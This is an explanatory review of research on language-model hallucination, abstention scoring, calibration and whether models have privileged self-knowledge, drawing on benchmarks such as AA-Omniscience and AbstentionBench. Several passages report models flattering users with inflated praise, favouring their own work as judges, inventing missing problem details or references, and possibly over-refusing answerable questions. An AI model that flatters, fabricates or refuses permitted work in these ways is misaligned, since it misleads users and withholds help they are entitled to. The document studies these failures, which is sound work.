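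Benchmarks also differ in how they grade hedged answers. SimpleQA counts a false statement as incorrect even if the model says it is not sure. In an example from the AA-Omniscience grading instructions, the model says that it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment but that it could have been either of two philosophers. The grader should mark this "not attempted". The choice of grader can matter just as much. Moon found that, for one reasoning model, a language model grader counted 20 per cent of replies as abstentions, while a program that looked for an explicit abstention in the first sentence counted 1 per cent.

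Scoring should also penalize abstaining too often. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, a model that is 90 per cent sure of an answer gives up 0.8 points on average by withholding it. Suppose a model knows 60 answers out of 100 with certainty but gives only 30 of them and abstains on everything else. Its error rate and hallucination rate are both zero, as they would be if it had given all 60. Its index is 30 instead of 60, so only the index and accuracy show that it abstains too often.

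A model that abstained on all 6,000 questions would score 0, which would still have ranked it fourth out of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues first tested. Every one of those models attempted at least 42 per cent of the questions. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could reduce the penalty for a wrong answer to 0.5. A model that answered everything and got half right would then score 25 instead of 0. But the chance of being right above which answering raises the expected score would fall from 50 to 33 per cent, so the test would reward more guessing.

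### When nobody states a threshold

Chatbot users rarely say how sure they want an answer to be. Kalai and colleagues concede that ordinary tests, which do not mention scoring, are closer to real use in this respect. A good score on an open rubric shows that a model can adjust to stated stakes, but a user who asks about the load limit of a lift will expect the model to infer the stakes. An invented acronym does less harm than an invented load limit, and overstating the limit is worse than understating it. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, which is consistent with any penalty above zero for a wrong answer.

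A company that builds a medical or legal service could write a threshold into its model's instructions, but Moon's results suggest that the model may not follow it. Tests could also score each question by the harm a wrong answer would do, without stating the stakes. Kalai and colleagues consider this possible but note that different harms are hard to assess.

Another option is for the model to give its answer with a confidence $q$ and let each user decide whether to rely on it. On Terven and colleagues' scale, a user with threshold $t$ who relies on the answer gets $y - t$, where $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Users rely on it only if their threshold is below $q$. If their thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average result is

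$$\int_0^q (y-t)\,dt = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,y-(q-y)^2\,\big]$$

This is exactly half the reward that Damani and colleagues used to train a model to report calibrated confidence. Rewarding calibrated confidence is therefore equivalent to rewarding good decisions across all thresholds, so nobody has to choose one. Spreading the thresholds evenly is a simplification, since few people would act on medical advice that was 10 per cent likely to be right. The approach also fails for users who ignore the stated confidence. Kalai and colleagues think it may be better to withhold doubtful answers from them.

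## Whether calibrated confidence amounts to self-knowledge

A model can be well calibrated without any information about itself. Suppose a test has 50 easy questions, which most models get right 90 per cent of the time, and 50 hard ones, which they get right 30 per cent of the time. A typical model that has learned to recognise hard questions could give 90 per cent confidence on the easy ones and 30 per cent on the hard ones. Its calibration error would be zero and its area under the ROC curve about 0.81. Anyone who knew which questions were hard could assign the same confidence levels without consulting the model.

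The model gets 15 of the 50 hard questions right. If it had information about its own memory, it would tend to be more confident on those 15 than on the other 35. To test for such information, researchers train a second model on the same record of the first model's behaviour and compare how well each predicts what the first model will do. If the first model predicts itself better, it may have privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outsider cannot get from the record.

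*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) argues that a model's correct report of its own temperature setting counts as introspection only if the model can report it more accurately than another model can guess it from the same text, since any reader can infer a high temperature from a bizarre sentence.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could predict what they would say, rather than whether they would be right. For example, a model had to predict whether the next number it wrote in a sequence would be even, or what the second character of its reply would be. It had to do this without writing out the reply or any reasoning.

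Each model learned from 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and a rival model learned from the same number of examples of that behaviour. On new tasks, Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4 per cent of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6 per cent of the time. Greater general ability cannot explain both results. A lack of data does not explain GPT-4o's lower accuracy at predicting Llama either, because that accuracy levelled off at about 35 per cent after 10,000 examples.

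Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's replies, without training it on any further questions about itself. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model internally works out its reply and then identifies the property it was asked about. This would explain why models did no better than guessing the most common answer when asked about long replies, such as the main character's name in a story they would write.

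*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that an advantage in self-prediction may only reflect differences between the two models. If Llama tends to follow "lion, tiger" with "bear", the same association may push it towards "e" when it has to name the second character of its next word. GPT-4o has different associations, so it is worse at predicting Llama's answer. On this account, Llama is using its own habits without any information about them. Testing each pair in both directions rules out general ability as the explanation, but not these differences in association.

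The advantage also depends on the task. GPT-4o was slightly better than Llama at predicting whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would sway Llama's answer (76.5 against 74.5 per cent). *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers, and also found no advantage for self-prediction. However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its own behaviour was more useful for predicting that behaviour than an explanation by another model, even a stronger one. Some of this advantage may come from the model having seen its own written reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which are not reasoning models, had it too. *Me, Myself, and $\pi$* (2026) concludes from a new benchmark that frontier models have privileged access to how they choose their outputs.

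Even a clear advantage here would not show that a model knows when it is wrong. Someone may correctly predict that she would answer "Sydney" if asked for the capital of Australia, without knowing that the answer is Canberra.

### Predicting one's own success

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, tested whether a model predicts its own correctness better than another model does. They trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict, from an MMLU question alone, whether Llama would answer it correctly. Llama's predictions were 77.6 per cent accurate and Qwen's were 78.2 per cent accurate. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because Llama answers about 78 per cent of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been about as accurate.

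Other models' records help predict whether a model will succeed, which is a better sign that success is predictable from outside. Xiao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to judge Gemma 3 27B's answers using only Gemma's record, and it had an area under the ROC curve of 0.81. A model of the same size trained on the records of eight models, including Gemma, reached 0.87. Much of what predicts one model's success therefore applies to other models too.

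This overlap in which questions models get right can also hide self-knowledge. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, recorded at the end of the question, before any answer. Each probe learned to predict whether one model would be right, from either that model's activations or another model's. Across all the questions, a model's own activations did not reliably give better predictions. But two models were both right or both wrong on about 80 per cent of the factual questions, so signs that one would succeed usually applied to the other too.

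Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked separately at the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations now had an advantage of 0.015 to 0.034 in ROC area in the comparison that included the larger Qwen3 32B. They had no advantage in mathematics. This makes sense because whether a model has retained an obscure fact depends on its own training, while much of what makes a mathematics problem hard is visible in the problem.

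The advantage on factual questions is real but very small. The published figures imply that the probes on a model's own activations had areas under the ROC curve of about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions, at best slightly better than chance. Choosing questions on which the models disagree also handicaps the outside probe, because any sign that the outside model will succeed on them is a sign that the other model will fail.

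### Forecasting success before and during a task

An agent often has to decide whether to start a task before it has an answer to judge. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python problems before trying it. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most gave higher estimates to problems they could solve than to ones they couldn't. Newer and larger models were generally no better at telling the two apart, except in the Claude family.

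In a second experiment, the models chose whether to accept each of nine successive programming contracts, which paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. Half the tasks were solvable, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average. The models saw the results of the contracts they had accepted. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to accept only about half the time, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and made almost nothing.

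With experience, Sonnet became more cautious but no better at recognising which tasks it could solve. Its caution made better use of the ability it already had. Suppose a model can solve 50 of 100 contracts, earning $1 for each success and losing $1 for each failure. Accepting all 100 earns nothing. If 35 of the 50 contracts it is most confident about are solvable, accepting only those earns 35 − 15 = $20. Experience can therefore improve a model's decisions without improving its ability to tell which tasks it can solve.

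This experiment cannot separate self-knowledge from a sense of how hard tasks are in general. Barkan and colleagues chose tasks that the models in the original group had either all solved or all failed, so an outsider who knew how hard the tasks were could have made equally good decisions.

Ten models also tried to fix faults in real software, estimating their chance of success after each action. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they later solved, which helped discrimination at first, but it also rose slowly on tasks they later failed. Discrimination was significantly better after the work than at the start for only four of the ten models. Reasoning models did no better than the others. The newest models tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better.

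*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) asked models to write questions that they would fail to answer. Nearly all the models wrote factual questions that they were clearly able to answer. They could instead have given a phrase only in scrambled form and asked for the second word of the original phrase. Such a question is easy to write but very hard to answer later.

### What a probe can and cannot show

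A successful probe shows that someone with an answer key can extract information about correctness from a model's activations, but not that the model uses that information. Similarly, a blood test can reveal an iron deficiency that the patient hasn't noticed and that hasn't changed her behaviour.

The information that probes pick up may not be about the model either. Ashuach and colleagues reduced the questions to their names and nouns and found that these alone explained much of the probes' success on factual questions. A probe can learn that the model usually gets questions about minor officials wrong without detecting whether it remembers a particular official.

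An especially useful probe would separate right answers from wrong ones that the model states with equal confidence. Findings conflict on what activations reveal about wrong answers. Ashuach and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Orgad and colleagues, which found that a model can encode the correct answer internally even when it gives a wrong one. They also cite Chi and colleagues, who found that when a model hallucinates because it has retrieved the wrong fact, its internal states look the same as when it is right. Each finding could hold for a different kind of error. If the model has stored the wrong fact, its internal states may contain no sign that the answer is wrong.

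*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) found that activations just before an answer contained a richer representation of confidence than either the token probabilities or the model's stated confidence. This is evidence that models express only part of the confidence information they hold, but it does not establish that the unexpressed part would reveal when a model is confidently wrong.

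### Why a model may answer despite signs that it should abstain

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, tried to find the parts of a model that determine whether it answers or abstains. They gave ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable questions had no known answer, and others came with passages that lacked the necessary information.

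Just before the model produced its first word, researchers took the score of the most likely token that would begin an answer and subtracted the score of the most likely token that would begin an abstention. A positive margin meant that the model was about to answer. The margin distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.81, but it was positive for 27 per cent of the unanswerable ones.

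The margin is approximately a sum of contributions from the model's attention heads, which move information between tokens, and its feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. Nguyen and colleagues attached a dial to each part and trained the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then repeated the training twice, once with pressure to turn every dial up and once with pressure to turn every dial down. The parts whose dials did not follow this pressure formed the circuit, typically about 5 per cent of all parts. Parts that promoted answering tended to act in earlier layers, and parts that promoted abstaining acted later, often too weakly to reverse the decision.

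Amplifying, by up to three times, the parts of the circuit that promote abstention cut wrongful answers to unanswerable questions from 30 to 20 per cent. But it raised wrongful abstentions on answerable ones from 32 to 42 per cent, so it mainly made the models more cautious. A small network trained to read the circuit's separate contributions raised the share of correct decisions by 12 percentage points and cut wrongful abstentions to 13 per cent. The circuit therefore contained useful information that the models had not fully used.

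However, that information concerned the question, and an outsider can see that a passage lacks the answer without knowing anything about the model reading it. Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, such as what a stranger's birthday is, where the model's own memory matters.

### Whether confidence controls abstention

Kumaran and colleagues tested GPT-4o on answerable questions, which they adapted from SimpleQA into multiple-choice form. They measured its confidence when it had to answer, then asked the same questions again with an option to abstain. Its earlier confidence predicted abstention much better than the question's difficulty or wording did. But they measured difficulty by how often GPT-4o itself answered correctly over 20 runs, so the comparison does not show whether an outsider could have predicted the abstentions equally well.

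GPT-4o also followed its confidence only loosely. It answered 43 per cent of the questions and got 69 per cent of those right, compared with 64 per cent when it had to answer everything. On a separate set of questions, its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with a ROC area of 0.90. With confidence that reliable, it should have got more than 80 per cent right by answering only the 43 per cent of questions on which it was most confident.

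To test for cause and effect, the researchers altered the activations of Gemma 3 27B. They took the average activations from 25 high-confidence answers, subtracted the average from 25 low-confidence ones, and added or subtracted the difference while the model worked on new questions. The model abstained 66.5 per cent of the time with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7 per cent with the strongest push towards high confidence.

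Changing the activations changed what the model did, which is much stronger evidence than a probe's success. But the researchers had defined high and low confidence partly by the probability the model gave to the abstention option, so the difference they added may have pushed the model directly towards or away from abstaining, as well as changing its confidence. Confidence defined this way was also a poor guide to correctness. The model got 54 per cent of its answers right when it abstained on hardly any questions, and only 59 per cent when it abstained on two-thirds of them.

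### A score based only on behaviour

Şenol and colleagues avoid claims about inner states altogether. Their Epistemic Honesty Quotient (EHQ) measures how models respond to 3,000 questions that they cannot answer or are unlikely to know the answer to. The questions are divided equally between invented people and things, events after the models' training, obscure facts, and values that the researchers had blacked out of a supplied document. The score is

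$$\text{EHQ} = 0.30R + 0.45A + 0.25C$$

where $R$ is the share of replies that abstain or hedge, $A$ is the share that avoid an unqualified false statement, and $C$ is one minus the calibration error on unqualified answers. The weights reflect a judgement that unqualified falsehoods do the most harm. Claude 5 Sonnet scored 0.74, 0.84 and 0.86 on the three parts, for a total of 0.81, the highest of the 14 models. GPT-4o mini had the lowest total, 0.31.

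$R$ and $A$ differ only by the share of unqualified correct answers, which are rare on these questions, so the two were almost perfectly correlated across models. Most of the total therefore measures restraint. For the blacked-out documents, Şenol and colleagues checked that the models were not simply refusing every question. The models held back in 97 per cent of cases when the value was missing and gave it correctly in 99 per cent when it was restored. The study did not check the other three categories this way, so high restraint there may partly be over-refusal.

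The program that sorted the replies was another weakness. On a sample of 560, it found restraint about 14 percentage points less often than human coders did, and its errors favoured the Claude models. Those models still took the top four places when the researchers used the human labels.

The stated confidence was hard to interpret too. Şenol and colleagues told models to report zero confidence when they gave no answer, but the share of abstentions followed by a zero ranged from 7 to 80 per cent. Some models reported 95 per cent or more, which may have been their confidence in the decision to abstain. The researchers excluded these numbers from $C$ because a calibration score is meaningless when the confidence and the answer concern different things.

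### Which kind of self-knowledge matters

Useful behaviour may be all that matters to someone choosing a chatbot, and Barkan and colleagues' contracts and the EHQ both test for it. For that purpose, it makes no difference whether a warning comes from the model or from a second model that has studied its record. But useful behaviour alone is a very weak standard for self-knowledge. A printed list of the functions a calculator lacks gives the user accurate warnings, but nobody would say that the calculator knows its limits.

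Privileged access, which the comparisons by Binder, Xiao and Ashuach and their colleagues bear on, is a much stricter standard, and probably too strict as a general requirement. A student who learns from her exam results that she is weak at geography knows something about herself, even though her teacher knows it too. If an outsider predicts better than the model does, the model may still have inner information, since the outsider may simply have more general knowledge. But it is good evidence of such information when the model predicts better. For correctness, the best evidence so far is the slight advantage on factual questions.

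On a third view, self-knowledge is information about oneself that governs what one does. An agent needs this kind to choose which of its steps to check. The interventions by Kumaran and Nguyen and their colleagues are the most relevant evidence, but the signals they changed were not clearly about the model's own knowledge. Ashuach and colleagues suggest a more direct experiment, altering the activations that carry the factual signal to see whether the model's answers become more or less accurate. Measuring abstention at the same time would show whether the model also uses that signal to decide when to answer.

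## Whether hallucination falls as models become more capable

A model can stop giving a wrong answer because it has learned the right one, because it now abstains, or because it has looked the answer up. All three lower the error rate, but they have different implications for whether models become more reliable as they become more capable. If knowing more were enough to prevent errors, errors would disappear as models improved. Abstaining is a separate behavior that developers may or may not train.

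AA-Omniscience, the knowledge test that scores a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as −1, helps separate these explanations. It allows no search or other tools, so a model's score can improve only if the model has more knowledge or abstains more often.

### From 86 per cent to 4 per cent

In mid-2026 Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model on the test, at 57 per cent, although its hallucination rate was 86 per cent. In November *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reported that Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate of any model that answered at least 45 per cent of the questions correctly. Artificial Analysis' leaderboard lists a rate of 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium reasoning setting. At the high setting, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives a rate of 11 per cent.

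The figures of 86 and 4 come from different versions of the test. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, added new ones and revised faulty ones. These changes can affect a model's results a great deal. At the high setting, Gemini 4 Argon, an earlier Google model, had a hallucination rate of 15 per cent on version 1 and 4 per cent on version 1.1, while its accuracy hardly moved, from 50 to 48 per cent. Some of its errors on version 1 may have been due to faulty questions.

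The hallucination rate also excludes correct answers, so the table shows all results as replies per 100 questions. Artificial Analysis doesn't always publish accuracy, hallucination rate and score together. The missing figures are calculated from its formulas and may be off by about a point because of rounding.

| Version | Model (reasoning setting) | Right | Wrong | Partial or abstained | Hallucination rate | Score |
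|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86% | 20 |
| 1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55 | 22 | 23 | 49% | 33 |
| 1 | Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 50 | 8 | 42 | 15% | 42 |
| 1 | GPT-6 Astra (max) | 63 | 19 | 18 | 51% | 43 |
| 1 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 67 | 24 | 9 | 73% | 43 |
| 1.1 | Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 46 |
| 1.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 54 |
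| 1.1 | Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% | 48 |
| 1.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 67 |

Models of similar ability can have very different error rates. The fairest comparison is between GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which took the same version of the test and were about equally accurate. GPT-5.5 gave 37 wrong answers per 100 questions and Gemini gave 22. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) rated Argon and GPT-6 Astra equal in general ability, with 53 each on its overall ranking, but Astra gave more than twice as many wrong answers as Argon. On version 1, the most accurate model in the table, Fable 5.1, gave about three times as many wrong answers as the least accurate, Argon.

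Scores have still risen quickly. Artificial Analysis (2025) found that frontier models scored only slightly above zero when the test launched in November 2025. According to Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra had reached 44 at its high setting before version 1.1 replaced the original questions.

### Knowing more and abstaining more

The replies in each row add up to 100, apart from rounding, so a fall in wrong answers means a rise in other kinds of reply. GPT-6 Astra gave 18 fewer wrong answers than GPT-5.5, with 6 more right answers and 12 more partial answers or abstentions. Greater knowledge therefore accounts for roughly a third of the improvement and greater caution for the rest.

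Google's improvement on version 1 came entirely from answering less often. Argon gave about 14 fewer wrong answers than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but also 5 fewer right ones. In Anthropic's most recent gain, from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, right answers instead rose from 67 to 79, while wrong ones fell from 24 to 12 and other replies stayed at about 9. The two Fable models took different versions of the test, but most models scored lower on the newer version, so the revision is unlikely to explain the rise in right answers. It may explain some of the drop in wrong ones. Memorisation is also an unlikely explanation, because Artificial Analysis found an average difference of only 0.2 points between 86 models' scores on public and private questions.

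At the high setting on version 1.1, Carbon gave 10 more right answers than Argon and 2 or 3 more wrong ones, so about four-fifths of its additional answers were right. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to guess, only 9 per cent of its additional answers were right, so Carbon was evidently doing something better than guessing. Either it knew more than Argon, or Argon's caution had led it to withhold answers it could have given correctly. The totals can't distinguish these explanations, but in both cases Carbon was more accurate and also made more errors.

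Which of these models is most reliable depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 1, Fable 5.2 scores 67 and Carbon 54. With a penalty of 3, Fable, Carbon and Argon all score between about 42 and 44. With a penalty of 9, which suits a user who needs to be 90 per cent sure, Argon scores about 29, Carbon about 17 and Fable about −29. Fable would therefore be the worst of the three for that user, even though it gave the most correct answers. Nobody told the models about these penalties, and they might have answered differently if someone had.

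A model with little knowledge can have a low hallucination rate. In Artificial Analysis' later listing, MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on version 1, at 1 per cent. LFM3-1.7B, which is not much larger, had the third-lowest rate on version 1.1. A ranking by hallucination rate alone puts these two above every model from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### When training to reason weakens abstention

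Many real questions, unlike those in AA-Omniscience, have no answer or leave out something that the answer depends on. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who has a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and wants to know how much to give. The model should reply by asking what the dog weighs.

Kirichenko and colleagues combined 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that a model should not answer outright. Some of these have no known answer or rest on a false premise, while others concern events after the model's training, depend on personal opinion or leave out necessary details. The researchers made some of them by deleting everything but the final question from mathematics and science problems. They counted a reply as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty, added caveats or pointed out what was missing, which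 is much broader than saying "I don't know". Their main measure was recall, which is how often a model abstained on the questions it should not answer outright. A small language model graded the replies and agreed with human judgements 88 per cent of the time.

Size made almost no difference to average recall, which was nearly the same for the Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The relation between accuracy and abstention varied with the type of question. Models that solved more of the complete mathematics problems abstained more often on those with missing information. But on questions whose answers had changed since training, models with higher accuracy abstained less. One plausible reason is that noticing a missing number is part of being good at mathematics, while remembering more old facts doesn't help a model notice that they are out of date.

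The best-known result comes from Kirichenko and colleagues, who compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were made from. Recall was 24 per cent lower on average in the reasoning models. It fell even in mathematics and science, where the reasoning training had improved accuracy. The reasoning models often made up details that were missing from a problem and then solved it.

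Two pairs of models are limited evidence for a claim about reasoning in general, and both pairs are now old. Better evidence about the cause comes from the benchmark's tests of Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. Learning from example answers and from human preferences improved abstention on most types of question. Abstention then got worse in the last stage, when reinforcement learning rewarded the model for answers that a program could check. If every training problem has an answer, the model is never rewarded for objecting to the problem.

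Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens increased its accuracy, but its abstention stayed level on one set of mathematics problems and got worse on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. Newer models show no uniform pattern on AA-Omniscience either. Fable 5.2's accuracy rose from 77 per cent at its high setting to 79 per cent at max, and it gave about one fewer wrong answer per 100 questions. Carbon's hallucination rate was higher at the high setting than at medium.

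Kirichenko and colleagues' results suggest a less drastic problem than the "fundamental inability to reason about uncertainty" they conclude models have. The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning before giving a definite answer, and a prompt that described when to abstain led models to abstain on more of the questions that called for it, without causing many needless abstentions. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models had an internal grasp of whether a problem was solvable but failed to abstain. However, doubt in the written reasoning is an imperfect sign that a model should abstain. Counting it as abstention also flagged more questions that the models should have answered, especially for s1.1, whose training encouraged it to keep questioning itself.

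Yin and colleagues found that training models on mathematics problems without tools made them call unavailable tools more often, so the problem affects models' actions as well as their answers. A call to a missing tool is less dangerous than an invented fact in one respect, because the software will usually return an error message. But the mathematics problems didn't reward such calls, so the increase must have been a side effect of what the training did reward. That makes it harder to dismiss AbstentionBench's result as a quirk of trick questions.

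### What rewarding abstention costs

Developers can add a penalty for wrong answers to the training reward, so that abstaining has a higher expected reward than answering when the probability of being correct is below a threshold. The model then also withholds some correct answers.

Suppose a model is given 100 questions. It has a 95 per cent chance of being right on each of 40 questions, a 60 per cent chance on each of another 30 and a 10 per cent chance on each of the remaining 30.

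| Penalty for a wrong answer | Questions answered | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 59 | 41 |
| 1 | 70 | 56 | 14 |
| 3 | 40 | 38 | 2 |

A penalty of 1 removes 27 wrong answers and only 3 right ones. Raising the penalty to 3 removes another 12 wrong answers but also 18 right ones. Abstaining loses few right answers while the model is withholding guesses that are very unlikely to be right, but it loses many once the model has to withhold answers that are more likely right than wrong. A model that could better distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones would lose fewer right answers at either penalty.

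Compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Argon gave up about one right answer for every three wrong ones it avoided. That is a reasonable trade for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does at least half as much harm as a right one does good. The ratio is only a rough estimate of the tradeoff, because the models may differ in what they know as well as in how readily they answer. The scores don't show whether Google achieved this with a penalty, a different mixture of examples or some other method.

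The small training experiments described earlier had mixed results. Damani and colleagues' model lost almost no accuracy, while Tan and colleagues' abstained on many questions it could have answered. Rewarding abstention clearly changes how often models abstain, but it is harder to make them abstain on the questions they would get wrong.

### Which weaknesses have faded

Benchmarks change and old models disappear from leaderboards, so one fault is hard to track over several years. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the experiments behind 50 widely cited claims about language models. They ran each experiment on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026, and fitted a trend to the size of the effect.

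A claim counted as expired if the trend had fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less. Of the 50 claims, 22 had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 had persisted and 3 had grown stronger.

One of the expired claims concerns invented references. In 2023 Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, for short literature reviews, and 55 per cent of the works it cited did not exist. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and found that these models rarely invented references, though some other models still do. The problem can remain after a claim has expired, since a fifth of the original 55 per cent is 11 per cent, which would still be a serious fault in a reference list.

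Other kinds of hallucination, such as false statements about niche subjects and invented names of software packages, have declined less. Improvement has been uneven even within GPT-6.1 Sol, which rarely invents references but has a hallucination rate of 54 per cent on version 1 of AA-Omniscience, according to Artificial Analysis.

This pattern fits Kalai and colleagues' singleton bound fairly well, because the bound applies to obscure facts but not to most references. The pattern does not prove their theory, since a post-trained model could abstain on obscure facts, though many models evidently still do not.

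The three effects that grew stronger are models' tendency to praise whatever the user prefers, their preference for their own work when they act as judges, and the unevenness of their supposedly random numbers. Not every form of flattery increased, since the claim that models abandon correct answers when challenged no longer holds. Users now have more reason to doubt a model's praise for an essay they obviously like, but the model is more likely to stand by a correct sum when they dispute it.

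Inflated praise has not declined along with invented references, which suggests that greater capability does not make models more honest in general. Developers can easily check whether a reference exists and train models not to invent references. They have no such check for an opinion about an essay, and the user's approval may even reward inflated praise.

The sample is also somewhat biased towards decline. Researchers are more likely to publish a weakness, and others to cite it, when the effect is large in the models of the time, which leaves more room for it to shrink. Once a failure is famous, developers have a reason to fix that particular failure. One of the expired claims concerns counting the letters in a word, and the disappearance of that failure is little evidence about errors that nobody has yet described. The 44 per cent is therefore better read as the rate at which well-known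 faults disappear than as the rate for all faults.

### Falling rates and growing totals

People may encounter more hallucinations in AI-written text even as each model produces fewer. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yian Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and found that the number of non-existent references rose sharply after language models came into wide use. It conservatively estimates that there were 146,932 in 2025. They were especially common in papers whose wording suggested AI assistance, and moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them.

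This does not contradict Queen and Zou. The papers date from 2025 or earlier, when many authors were using older models, and the total number of invented references depends on how many people ask for as well as on the share that are invented. If that share fell from 50 to 5 per cent while people asked for twenty times as many references, the number of invented ones would double. Voss reports a similar increase in American courts, where a public tracker had identified 1,598 cases involving AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. Some of that rise may be due to judges and opposing lawyers checking more carefully.

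### Looking answers up

Search could also have helped with the invented references, because a model with access to a catalogue can check whether a book exists. A low rate of fake references could mean that a model remembers more real works, leaves out doubtful ones or checks them first. AA-Omniscience is more informative here because models can't look anything up during the test. Scores on it improved greatly in 2026, and for OpenAI and Google the gains came more from abstention than from knowledge.

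That result leaves open how much search adds in ordinary use. Search can supply a fact that a model never learned, such as the birthday of a stranger with a public web page, but the model must still notice when the page it has found does not contain the answer. Several of the sets in AbstentionBench test something close to this by giving models a passage or a medical case that lacks necessary information. On MediQ, a set of medical questions with incomplete details about the patient, recall was close to zero. Newer models nearly always declined to answer questions about Şenol and colleagues' blacked-out documents, but a black bar is a more obvious gap than an allergy left out of a patient's record.

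A model that has the right documents can still report them incorrectly. Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work that Artificial Analysis runs, compares everything an agent produces with the source documents for the task. Work that meets every item on the marking scheme gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. A lawyer reading such work would find all the required points in it, and would discover the invented one only by checking the sources.
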